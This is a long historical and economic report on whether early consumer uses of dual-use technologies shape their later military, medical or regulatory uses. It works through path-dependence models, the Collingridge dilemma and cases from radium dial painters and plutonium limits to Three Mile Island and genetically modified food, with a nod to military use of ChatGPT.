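# How the first consumer uses of dual-use technologies affect their later high-stakes use, from radium to frontier AI

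## What counts as an early consumer use, and how it could matter later

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions, to anyone who opened an account. Almost four years later, on 31 August 2026, the US Department of Defense launched ChatGPT Mil, a version for its own staff to use in unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The platform that carries it is open to some 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

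Many technologies, including radium, satellite navigation, hobby drones and face recognition, have had both consumer uses and military, medical or police ones, though the consumer uses didn't always come first. Whether the order matters is an open question. An early mass market might affect how governments later regulate a technology, how readily people accept it in serious settings, and what armies and hospitals use. It might also have no effect.

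### Dual use, consumer use and high-stakes use

The term "dual use" has two senses, which writers often confuse. It comes from export control law, which requires a government licence to supply certain goods, software or software access to foreign countries or persons. In that law, a dual-use item is one with both civil and military applications. In research ethics, the term more often means that the same thing can do good or harm. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, identifies four definitions in use: a loose one in newspapers about beneficial research in the wrong hands, a neutral one about civilian and military suitability, the legal one in the European Union's 2021 export-control regulation, and a philosophical one about good and bad purposes. The legal definition is the most exact, but Hähnel points out that it lists the controlled items without explaining what they have in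 common.

The line between civil and military uses does not always match the line between harmless and harmful ones. Hähnel's example is a pattern-recognition algorithm that could pick out military targets or, after adaptation, cancer cells. An army hospital that uses it to find tumours is making a military use of it that harms nobody, and a civilian stalker can do harm by using similar software on photographs. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, in *Creative Uses of IT*, trace the two distinctions to the history of different fields. States held a monopoly on nuclear technology, so it seemed natural to separate civil from military uses. In the life sciences the worry was terrorists and laboratory accidents, so the World Health Organization defines the problem by outcome, as research with a clear benefit that someone could easily misapply.

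Here a dual-use technology is one with ordinary civilian uses and also uses in war, or uses that can cause grave harm. One objection to including computing, cited by Riebe and colleagues, is that information technology is general-purpose and, unlike a pathogen or fissile material, does no direct harm in itself. The objection has some force, since almost any general-purpose technology fits this broad definition. It matters less if we classify uses rather than the technologies themselves.

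Consumer use means use by the public of a product that is sold or given away in large numbers. A free app counts, but a prototype in the hands of fifty enthusiasts does not. High-stakes use is use where failure or misuse can get people killed or imprisoned, or disable essential services, as in war, policing, medicine and infrastructure. The classification depends on how a product is used, so a soldier who flies a shop-bought drone over a trench is putting a consumer product to a high-stakes use. A military product can likewise have low-stakes uses, and much of the work people do with ChatGPT Mil is probably ordinary office work.

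### Five routes from one use to the other

An early consumer use can affect a later one in at least five ways.

- Evidence of harm: millions of ordinary users run into injuries and failures that a small trial would miss, and regulators of the serious use later draw on that record.
- Law: a rule that legislators write for a consumer product, or an exemption they grant it, stays on the books and governs the serious use as well.
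- Public attitudes: people transfer the opinion they formed of one use to another use or to a similar technology, which psychologists call attitude spillover.
- Industrial supply: consumer sales pay for factories, engineers and cheaper parts, and armed forces or hospitals then buy from the same suppliers.
- Carried-over data or design: records, default settings or physical dimensions from the consumer product survive inside the later system.

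The last of these can persist after every reason for the original choice has gone. The standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, is a clear example, although it did not begin with a consumer product. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for his railways. Most engineers since have favoured a broader gauge, but Stephenson's is still used, even for trains that travel at 300 kilometres an hour.

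The routes can have opposite effects. A scandal over a consumer product can lead to stricter laws while sales of the same product make the military version cheaper. Even for one technology, there may be no single answer to whether consumer use helped or hindered.

### How early arrivals can settle an outcome

Economists call this kind of persistence "path dependence". A later outcome depends on earlier events because early choices make some later choices cheaper or easier than others. According to Puffert, the economic historian Paul David gave three conditions for it: the parts of a system must fit together, a technique must gain value as more people use it, and the investment must be hard to reverse.

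*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) supplied the standard model. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half of them (type R) initially prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. But each technology becomes more valuable to new users as more people choose it, because makers improve it with experience or users gain from sharing a standard.

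In symbols, an S-type person gets a + s·n(A) from technology A and b + s·n(B) from technology B. The letters a and b stand for that person's starting values (b is the larger), n(A) and n(B) for the numbers of earlier adopters, and s for the gain from each earlier adopter. The S-type deserts B as soon as

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / s.

From then on both types choose A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in. The same reasoning with the letters swapped gives the point at which R-types stop choosing A.

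This can take only a few people. In an invented example, everyone's favourite technology starts at 15 points and the other at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to it. The threshold is the 5-point gap divided by 2, or 2.5, so a lead of three adopters is enough. That lead exists if the first three people to arrive happen to be R-types.

| Arrival | Type | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Choice |
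|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 15 | 10 | A |
| 2 | R | 17 | 10 | A |
| 3 | R | 19 | 10 | A |
| 4 | S | 16 | 15 | A |
| 5 | S | 18 | 15 | A |
| 6 | S | 20 | 15 | A |

All six people end up with A, including three who would have preferred B. If the S-types arrive first, the same six people with the same tastes all end up with B. If the types alternate, the market splits three and three, and either technology could still win.

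*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, treats the lead as a gambler's fortune that moves up or down by one until it hits a limit. (Its formula for the equal-odds case swaps A and B; the figures here use the corrected version.) With the numbers above, each technology begins with an even chance. A's chance of taking the market rises to two in three if the first arrival is an R-type, and to five in six if the first two are. Majority taste protects A only weakly, since B still wins about 23 per cent of the time even when R-types make up 60 per cent of arrivals.

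A consumer-first release is a special case because the seller, rather than chance, largely decides who chooses first. Suppose the R-types are households, the S-types are hospitals, and all the households choose first. A then has a large lead before any hospital chooses. Whether the hospitals follow depends on s, the amount a hospital gains from each household's earlier choice. Much of the argument over any historical case is about the size of s. If s is 2 points, three households are enough to move the hospitals. If it is a tenth of a point, it takes more than fifty, and if hospitals gain nothing from household use, no number of households will move them. The threshold is also higher if a hospital starts with a strong preference against A, for instance because its regulator demands a certified device.

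Popular retellings of Arthur's result tend to leave out its converse. In an earlier working version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur worked out what happens when a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are taken. Adopters then move towards whichever option is behind, the market settles near an even split, and the order of arrival no longer affects the outcome. So an early use has a lasting effect only where there is self-reinforcing feedback.

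Economists also disagree about whether lock-in does any damage. In Arthur's second example, A starts at 10 points and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Beyond thirty adopters B would be better for everyone, but nobody wants to be the first to take 4 points when A offers 10. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the theory's best-known critics, replied that a firm that owned B would foresee the profit and sell below cost until enough people had joined. Puffert answers that people seldom have such foresight about new products in untested markets. Still, the critics' point fits consumer technology fairly well. Arthur assumed technologies that nobody owns or promotes, whereas most consumer products have an owner with a marketing budget, and giving a product away to the public may be the kind of bid for an early lead that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind.

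### Collingridge's dilemma

Arthur's model concerns choices between technologies. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a related problem for governments. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

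Mass consumer use is one of the fastest ways to find out what a technology does to people, since effects show only after wide use. It is also one of the fastest ways to create customers, employees and investors who will resist a change. Someone who argues for early public release as a way of learning has to hope that the knowledge arrives before these groups form, so the practical question in each case is which came first.

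How binding the dilemma is remains debatable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, notes that Collingridge based it mainly on nuclear power and on air and water pollution, with the history of the car as background, and that the decades since have gone better than he implied. Industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road but did clean them up, though late. Control has worked best where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, such as a known pollutant, or where engineers could build several layers of safety into a small number of facilities. It has worked worse where harm depends on how people respond to the technology, and where the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability. A mass-market chatbot seems much closer to these harder cases than a power station does.

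Collingridge thought control was still possible. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to rely on any single one, and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read these remedies. By Collingridge's standard, a consumer launch is less worrying when rival designs survive it and when the maker can withdraw or alter the product afterwards.

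### Three tests for influence

It is easy to claim that a consumer fad led to a weapon or a law, so this report applies the same three tests to every case, from radium to chatbots, to help check whether the claim is true.

Timing comes first because it is the easiest criterion to check. The test is whether large numbers of the public used the technology before the armed forces, police, hospitals or utilities did. The relevant date is the start of mass use, which can be decades after the invention or first sale.

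A documented link is a record that connects the two uses, such as a hearing in which legislators cite the consumer product, a contract with the same supplier, a statute that carries over a definition, or a survey that measures the same people's opinions of both uses. A resemblance between the two uses is not enough. The debate over the QWERTY keyboard shows how much can depend on a missing record. David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY machines first, so offices bought the machines that trained typists knew. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that makers of other keyboards could have offered training themselves. As Puffert observes, they produced no evidence that those makers did so in the years that mattered, and the dispute still depends on who taught the typists.

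The last test is to consider what would probably have happened without the consumer use, and most claims have difficulty passing it. A legislator may cite a consumer scandal in support of a law that would have passed anyway. No experiment can settle the question, but it helps to look at a country that skipped the consumer phase, a similar technology that never had one, or an abandoned rival that engineers can still assess. Arthur used this last kind of evidence to question the usual account that petrol cars beat steam cars because they were better. He cited later engineering studies suggesting that a steam car with the same years of development might have done as well, and noted that one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead from 1896 to 1898. This doesn't prove that steam would have won, but it makes the usual account considerably less certain. A historical case seldom supports much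 more than that kind of shift in probability.

### Why famous cases mislead

The cases that people remember are not a fair sample. Historians are more likely to write about a consumer product that poisoned its buyers and led to a new law than about one that the public used for twenty years with no later effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 technologies had a consumer phase and that it changed the later use of 10 of them. If historians wrote about 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, half of the known cases would show influence, although the true share was one in ten. Neat turning points are also overrepresented in the record. Popular accounts credit QWERTY's success to victory in a single typing contest, but Liebowitz and Margolis found that typists on rival keyboards had won other well-known contests. The best available correction is to look for cases where the influence was weak,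 absent or reversed, though even those must have been prominent enough for somebody to record.

Comparisons with AI raise a further difficulty, which scholars have examined most closely in work on the nuclear analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, in four areas: the technology's early development, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics point to serious differences between the two technologies. AI is software with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states took the lead early in the nuclear case, and AI has produced nothing like the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

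Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It gives writers terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing the differences more exactly, and it widens the range of proposals that people will discuss. It also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The comparison is also useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

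This is a fair defence of analogy as a source of ideas, but it gives less support to analogy as a basis for prediction. Hatz repeats historians' own cautions that history has no direct counterfactuals, that the nuclear age happened only once, and that the surviving record may be biased. She adds that AI changes so quickly that the best comparison may change before researchers have finished with the last one. None of her four areas concerns consumer products, although shops were selling radioactive goods to the public decades before the bomb.

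## Radium, X-rays and nuclear energy, 1900–1979

Most of those goods contained radium, a metal that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898. Radium gives off alpha particles, which cannot get through skin but badly damage tissue from inside the body. Mixed with zinc sulphide, it makes a paint that glows in the dark for years. George Kunz painted the hands of his own watch with such a paint in 1903, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that later kept records of people with radium in their bodies. By 1920 the industry had made more than a million luminous watches and clocks, and the US Radium Corporation of New Jersey also sold a $3 kit called Undark for painting things at home.

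Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, describes a luminous paint industry that grew quickly by supplying dials and signs to the army and navy in the First World War, and that also developed a market for watches. Military and consumer use of the dials therefore began at about the same time. Consumer use clearly came first only when compared with the atomic bomb project of the 1940s.

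### Drinkers and painters

People also took radium as medicine. C. Everett Field, a physician who had once managed a radium company's New York office, claimed in 1926 to have given 6,000 intravenous treatments. The best-known tonic was Radithor, a radium water that William Bailey sold for a dollar a bottle. The public bought about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930.

Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh businessman and sportsman, drank Radithor for several years and died in 1932 with a decayed jaw and a brain abscess. *Time* gave his death a full page, and sales of Radithor ended. The doctors who examined his body estimated that he had drunk about 1,400 bottles. After an exhumation in 1965, researchers calculated that he had swallowed about 5,000 microcuries of radium. (One microcurie is the radioactivity of one microgram of radium-226, the ordinary form of radium.) At the 2 microcuries that Bailey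 claimed for each bottle, this would be closer to 2,500 bottles.

Unlike Byers, who was a consumer, the dial painters took in radium at work, while making goods for consumers and the armed forces. Most were young women. To paint small numerals they pointed their brushes with their lips, swallowing a little paint each time. To estimate how much, Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University professor hired by US Radium, spent a week collecting the cloths on which painters at one factory wiped their brushes. He concluded that a painter who used her lips could swallow half a gram of paint a day. Estimates of the paint's strength varied, so that amount could contain from 2.5 to 17 microcuries of radium, about as much as one to eight bottles of Radithor.

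### Proving the harm

In 1924 a dentist, Theodor Blum, described a dial painter's diseased jaw and called the condition "radium jaw". Harvard researchers brought in by US Radium also suspected the radium, but the company held back their paper because of lawsuits. Flinn reported in 1926 that the industry was safe. He changed his mind after a dial painter in Connecticut broke her thigh bone just by tripping, and measurements showed about 100 microcuries of radium in her body.

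Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of the New Jersey county where US Radium had its plant, had by then produced much better evidence. In 1925 he and his colleagues detected gamma rays from living painters and found radon, the gas radium decays into, in their breath. Bone samples left marks on dental X-ray film. In 1929 he reported two cases of bone sarcoma, a rare cancer, among 15 women who had died of radium poisoning, which was too many to be a coincidence. By 1931 he had counted five cases among 18 workers from the plant who had died.

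Estimates of the death toll differ. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Radium Girls* (2017) gives more than 50 deaths by 1927. A federal survey of 31 plants, published in 1929, found radium poisoning in 15 dial painters who had died and 18 who were still living. The survey will have missed some cases, but we know how its investigators arrived at their figures. The remedy was simply to stop painters from pointing their brushes with their lips. Employers did so, and Argonne National Laboratory knows of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the trade after 1925.

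Radium only partly fits the idea that a mass market reveals harm because so many people use the product. Owners of luminous watches were in little danger, and people who drank radium tonics were hard to trace. Argonne's files listed only about 80 drinkers of the tonic Radithor, and private doctors left almost no usable records. But the watch factories had employment lists, and former workers could name the colleagues beside them in old company photographs. Demand for the watches had created a group of workers who were similar in age, did similar work and had received a measurable dose. Most of what scientists know about radium in the body comes from these workers.

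### From 27 people to a safety limit

Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to measure radium in a living person. The body exhales some of the radon that the radium produces, and the rest decays inside the body and gives off gamma rays. Evans measured both and added them together. By 1940 there were reliable figures for 27 people.

By then the United States was preparing for war and needed luminous dials for aircraft, ships and gun sights. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, set up a committee to write safety rules for the paint, with Martland, Flinn and Evans among its members. Of the 27 people, the seven with no more than 0.5 microcurie of radium in their bodies had no symptoms, while the 20 with 1.2 to 23 microcuries all did. In 1941 the committee chose 0.1 microgram as the most radium that anyone's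 body should ever contain.

The margin of safety was larger than it looks. A limit of 0.1 is a twelfth of the lowest amount that went with symptoms, but most of those people had taken in their radium 20 or more years earlier and had since lost nearly all of it. Later work on patients at an Illinois mental hospital, whom doctors had injected with radium as a treatment, gave a formula for the fraction that remains after t days:

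R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

After 20 years, or about 7,300 days, R, the fraction of absorbed radium still in the body, is roughly half of one per cent. A person who still had 1.2 microcuries at that point would have absorbed more than 200 microcuries.

The national standard was based on only 27 people, but later evidence suggests that the limit was cautious. In *The Saga of the Radium Dial Painters*, Toohey sorts 759 measured cases by radium intake.

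| Radium intake (microcuries) | People | Bone tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 | 644 | 0 |
| 100–249 | 27 | 2 |
| 250–499 | 32 | 9 |
| 500–999 | 18 | 8 |
| 1,000–2,499 | 22 | 15 |
| 2,500 or more | 16 | 4 |

The rate in the last row may be lower because some of the most heavily exposed people died of other radiation damage before a tumour could develop.

### Plutonium

The limit worked as intended, since the workers who painted dials during the war showed no rise in radium intake. It also had a second use, which the committee could not have planned, in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. In January 1944 the project was about to receive its first grams of plutonium, a metal that nobody had handled in such quantities. *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, by Moss and Eckhardt, reconstructs the project's response from memos and minutes.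 Glenn Seaborg, its leading plutonium chemist, had probably heard of a paper by Evans on the dial painters. On 5 January he wrote to the health director, Robert Stone, to ask for a study of how plutonium moves through the body. The museum's account quotes a diary entry in which Seaborg describes "a disturbing vision" of the dial painters as he walked round his laboratory.

Animal tests had not yet begun, so at a meeting on 19 January Stone estimated plutonium's danger from physics. Plutonium, like radium, emits alpha particles, and he expected it to settle in bone. But a microgram of plutonium has only about one-seventeenth the activity of a microgram of radium. Radium and its decay products also release more alpha energy, which adds roughly another factor of three. Stone therefore judged plutonium to be 50 times less dangerous than radium by weight, and the project set its limit at 5 micrograms,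 50 times the radium limit of 0.1 microgram.

The project's doctors also borrowed working methods. Louis Hempelmann ran the health group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In February he and others went to Boston to see how the radium industry handled its material. He later recalled that they had seen a dial-painting plant where people worked under hoods and tested surfaces for contamination, and that "our procedures were patterned after that". Minutes from the same month support his recollection, since they record a suggestion that staff might handle plutonium under hoods, "like Ra" (radium). By March the laboratories had introduced masks, gloves and protective clothing.

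The National Park Service's *B Reactor Health Physics Exhibit* describes the project's mandatory guidelines as based directly on radium standards. This is right about the first plutonium limit but oversimplifies the rest. Herbert Parker, who introduced work permits at the reactors in Washington State, started from a 1934 committee's advice on both X-rays and radium, so experience in hospitals and laboratories also mattered.

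Without the dial painters, the project would probably have had safety rules but a much looser limit, or none. The exhibit quotes an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, who thought that managers could reasonably have refused the stricter precautions in that case. They would surely have taken some precautions, because the senior doctors had trained in radiology and knew that radiation was dangerous. But the doctors could not have known from other sources that a tiny amount of radioactive material in the bones might cause cancer decades later. Very few of the plutonium experiments on animals had run for more than six or seven months by the end of 1945. Rats would also have been misleading, because Evans and his colleagues found that a rat needs 150 times as much radium as a person, weight for weight, to develop the same chronic symptoms.

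### Working out human toxicity from animals

Evans later set out a better way to use the radium data. Nobody could ethically measure how much plutonium gives people cancer, but researchers could give both metals to animals and compare the results:

(plutonium toxicity in humans) ÷ (radium toxicity in humans) = (plutonium toxicity in animals) ÷ (radium toxicity in animals)

Researchers can measure three of these four quantities and use them to calculate the fourth. The method assumes that the ratio is about the same in every species, even though the doses differ. This is a weaker assumption than that people respond like rats once body size is accounted for, and researchers can partly check it by repeating the comparison in several kinds of animal.

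Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1950) cites experiments by Austin Brues on 1,000 rats, 600 mice and 37 rabbits. Plutonium was 12 to 15 times as toxic as radium per microcurie injected, and 4 to 5 times as toxic per microcurie retained in the body. The second ratio is the relevant one for a limit on body content, because such a limit concerns retained material. Dividing the radium limit of 0.1 microcurie by 5 gives 0.02 microcurie of plutonium, which weighs about 0.3 microgram. Dividing by 4 gives about 0.4 microgram.

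American officials had just adopted a similar limit of 0.5 microgram, or 0.032 microcurie, a tenth of Stone's figure. Stone had in effect treated a microcurie of plutonium as a third as dangerous as a microcurie of radium, but the animal experiments showed it to be several times more dangerous. Toohey's simplified calculation gives roughly the same result. Plutonium releases about half as much alpha energy per decay as radium, but all of it falls on the bone surface, which makes it about five times as damaging. Multiplying the radium limit of 0.1 microcurie by 2/5 gives 0.04 microcurie, or roughly 0.6 microgram.

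### Where radium was a poor guide

Stone's figure was wrong largely because the two metals behave differently in the body. Radium resembles calcium and becomes buried in bone mineral, while plutonium stays on bone surfaces, next to living cells. In the early animal studies, about 30 per cent of the plutonium went first to the liver. Plutonium also leaves the body much more slowly. Rats passed about 23 per cent of a dose of radium in their urine within 25 days, but only 2.5 per cent of a dose of plutonium.

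Radium and plutonium also entered workers' bodies by different routes. People absorb about a fifth of the radium they swallow but almost none of the plutonium. Toohey concludes that none of the dial painters would have developed cancer if their paint had contained plutonium instead of radium. Plutonium workers were in danger from inhaling dust and from cuts, and the dial painters' experience was of little use in guarding against either.

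The most serious problem was measuring plutonium in a living person. Evans could detect radium from radon and gamma rays, but neither method works for plutonium. Doctors had to test urine instead, and to interpret the results they needed to know what share of its plutonium the human body excretes each day. Animal tests could not establish this, because the rate varied as much as fivefold between species. From April 1945, doctors working with the project injected plutonium into 18 people, most of them hospital patients, who may not have known what they were receiving. Even then, doctors relied on the radium cases to know what effects to look for. ACHRE, the presidential committee that investigated these experiments in the 1990s, cites a 1950 letter in which a Los Alamos scientist told doctors which bone changes to expect in surviving patients, based on what Evans had recently observed.

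### X-rays in the shoe shop

The shoe-fitting X-ray machine had much less effect on what came later. Customers put their feet into a slot in a wooden cabinet and looked through a viewer at the bones of their toes inside the new shoes. Shops began to install these machines in the 1920s, and the United States had about 10,000 by the early 1950s.

Shoe-fitting X-ray machines gave substantial doses of radiation. In 1946 the American Standards Association recommended a maximum of 2 roentgens to the feet per five-second exposure, and no more than 12 exposures a year for a child. (A roentgen is an older unit of X-ray exposure; a modern chest X-ray involves one or two hundredths of one.) A 1948 survey in Detroit found machines producing 16 to 75 roentgens a minute. At those rates, a 20-second exposure gave the feet between 5 and 25 roentgens, and some radiation scattered to the rest of the body and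 to the sales staff. Pennsylvania became the first state to ban the machines in 1957, and by 1970, 33 states had banned them.

Shoe-fitting X-ray machines lasted more than thirty years, although a few years of research had been enough to end lip-pointing. One likely reason is that X-rays leave no residue in the body. Radium stayed in a dial painter's bones as a record of her dose, which Martland could measure in 1925 and Argonne could still measure in the 1960s. Many shoe-shop customers were exposed to X-rays, but a woman who developed cancer twenty years after buying school shoes had no such record and no workmates with the same rare disease.

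There is also no clear sign that the shoe machines influenced the rules for hospitals or nuclear plants. Expertise seems to have moved the other way. Hempelmann, who had gone to Boston in 1944 to learn from the dial industry, was one of the doctors who warned about the shoe machines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1949.

### The bomb before the power station

Unlike radium and X-rays, nuclear fission reached the public first as a weapon, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

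The industrial link from military to civilian use is easy to document. The navy's reactor office directed the work at Shippingport, which used a pressurised-water reactor, the type the navy had developed for its submarines. Most of the world's power reactors are still of that type. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that naval spending had given water-cooled reactors an early lead over rivals that might have proved better. This is the process in Arthur's model, with the armed forces as the first adopters.

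It is harder to establish whether the bomb also damaged public opinion of power stations. The best-known research on the question is by the psychologist Paul Slovic, whose 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk* summarised a decade of it. He and his colleagues had asked small groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, a group of business and professional people ranked it eighth, and experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth.

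The League members and students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than almost anything else on the list, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the gap. They feared an exceptional year, in which many of them could imagine tens of thousands of deaths. Slovic found that two groups of qualities largely explained such judgements. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and its dread score was close to that of nuclear weapons. Slovic attributed part of the public's anxiety to this association with weapons, which would make it a case of attitude spillover.

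The ratings suggest that the bomb was the cause, but they do not prove it. Someone who had never heard of Hiroshima might still dread a reactor accident that released invisible radiation over a city. The lay groups were also local, with only a few dozen people in each.

### The bomb or Three Mile Island?

Three Mile Island is the usual alternative explanation. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator errors let a reactor at this Pennsylvania power station lose its cooling water, and part of the core melted. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. Yet Slovic considered that no other accident in American history had burdened society so much, since it brought stricter regulation, tougher opposition and more expensive electricity. His explanation was that people treat a train crash as a misfortune within a system they understand, but see a small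 reactor failure as a sign that the experts do not have the reactor under control and that worse may follow.

The distrust began before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Slovic's group had already collected its rankings by then. In November 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against switching on a completed nuclear power station. American utilities had placed their last reactor orders of the period by the end of 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

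The atomic bomb alone does not easily explain public opposition to nuclear power. In a 1975 Harris poll, thirty years after Hiroshima, 63 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear power stations and 19 per cent opposed it. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, built one of the largest nuclear power programmes in the world. In American polls, support fell to about half soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and opponents became the majority during the 1980s.

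The bomb probably influenced how people reacted to nuclear power, but its effect depended on circumstances. It made catastrophe easy to picture, but this did little to stop construction while the plants seemed to work and electricity was in demand. When a plant failed in public, people already had an idea of the worst that could happen, and an accident that killed nobody had consequences out of proportion to the injuries it caused.

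No country's history shows what would have happened if civilian reactors had come first, but X-rays offer a rough comparison. They also involve invisible radiation that can cause cancer, but the public first encountered them in hospitals and, later, in shoe shops. League members ranked them 22nd of the 30 risks, while the experts ranked them seventh. This is consistent with a harmless first impression having a lasting benefit for a technology's reputation. However, X-rays also benefit patients directly, and people often judge the same science differently depending on how it is used, as they later did with genetic modification in food and in medicine.

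## Genetically modified food and medicine, 1982–2026

Recombinant DNA is the technique of cutting a gene out of one organism and putting it into another. It allows a bacterium to make a human hormone, or a crop to survive a weedkiller. It can also make a disease harder to treat, and Soviet weapons scientists used it in the 1980s in work on antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Torgersen (2004), in *The real and perceived risks of genetically modified organisms*, dates the debate over the technique's risks to the voluntary moratorium on some experiments that scientists agreed to around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference in California.

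Consumer products cannot have shaped the basic law on biological weapons, because the treaty banning these weapons opened for signature in 1972, before anyone had sold a genetically modified organism. Consumer products could more plausibly have affected medicine.

### Insulin, tomatoes and soya

In October 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. Genentech developed it and Eli Lilly sold it to diabetics, who until then had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. This high-stakes use came twelve years before modified tomatoes reached the shops, so food could not have helped the medicine gain acceptance. But a respected medicine might have made people more willing to accept the food, or a dispute over food might later have turned people against the medicine.

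Insulin gives little support to the idea, drawn tentatively from the history of X-rays, that a good first impression can protect a technology's reputation. In Germany even genetically engineered insulin was contentious. A court in Hesse halted the chemical company Hoechst's insulin plant in 1989, and production did not begin until 1998. Torgersen describes the early European disputes as mostly about this kind of closed industrial production. By the 1990s they had died down in most countries, and biotechnology seemed likely to become as uncontroversial as the pharmaceutical industry. Then modified crops and foods arrived, and opposition appeared even in countries where the public had been fairly positive.

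The first genetically modified foods met little resistance from shoppers. Calgene, another Californian company, began selling its Flavr Savr tomato in 1994. It had added a gene that slowed softening, so growers could leave the fruit on the plant longer. Calgene told shoppers about the modification and many still bought the tomatoes, but they cost too much to grow and ship and were off the market within a few years. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled as genetically modified, and the purée was cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind. Shoppers bought well over a million cans.

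The soya arrived at the end of the same year. The American company Monsanto had engineered soya plants to survive its own weedkiller, Roundup, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Modified beans made up a few per cent of the 1996 American harvest, and traders mixed them with the rest before shipping them to Europe. The European Commission had approved the beans that April, so the import was legal, but foods made with them carried no label to identify them. Soya flour, oil and lecithin go into bread, margarine, chocolate and many other processed foods, so shoppers could hardly avoid the beans. Bauer and Gaskell, in *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*, treat this cargo as a turning point in the technology's public image.

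### Why Europeans objected

Farmers gained easier weed control and Monsanto gained sales of both seed and weedkiller, but shoppers got the same food at the same price. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000) found that people supported an application only if they thought it useful, and that the first modified foods fell short on usefulness. Torgersen cites later survey work in which many respondents hardly cared about risk and objected because they saw no benefit. He argues that telling them the risk was tiny did not address their objection, because it makes no sense to accept even a small risk for nothing.

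Gaskell thinks the crucial concern about genetically modified food was the lack of labels, which left shoppers no choice. He also suspects that mad cow disease played a part. In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, British ministers announced that the disease had probably infected and killed people. Nine months later, shoppers had to rely on official assurances about genetically modified soya.

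The tomato purée offers a rough check on these explanations. It sold well in Britain throughout the worst of the mad cow crisis, so the crisis alone does not explain the hostility to soya. Unlike the soya, the purée had a label and a lower price. The comparison is imperfect because sales figures leave out shoppers who saw the label and decided not to buy. Shops eventually stopped selling the purée too. In Gaskell's account, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that it would use no modified ingredients, and larger rivals followed, mainly to stay competitive. Members of his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that the food had always been unsafe.

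Bauer and Gaskell also warn against attributing everything to one shipment of soya. Public argument about biotechnology had been building since the 1970s, and they think the soya might have been quickly forgotten at another time. Another shock followed in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell notes that within three days press coverage had moved from animal cloning to eugenics and designer babies. Any change in European opinion after 1996 could therefore be partly due to Dolly as well as the soya.

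### Did distrust of food spread to medicine?

Even before the soya arrived, people were warier of genetic engineering in food than in medicine. In an experiment published in 1995, psychologists gave 176 members of the public questionnaires about genetic engineering in either food production or medicine. Those who read about food saw more risk and less benefit and had stronger ethical objections, but they did not think the technology was less under control. Moving genes between unlike organisms, such as a plant and an animal, did not worry people more than moving them between similar ones. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the soya affair widened an existing gap.

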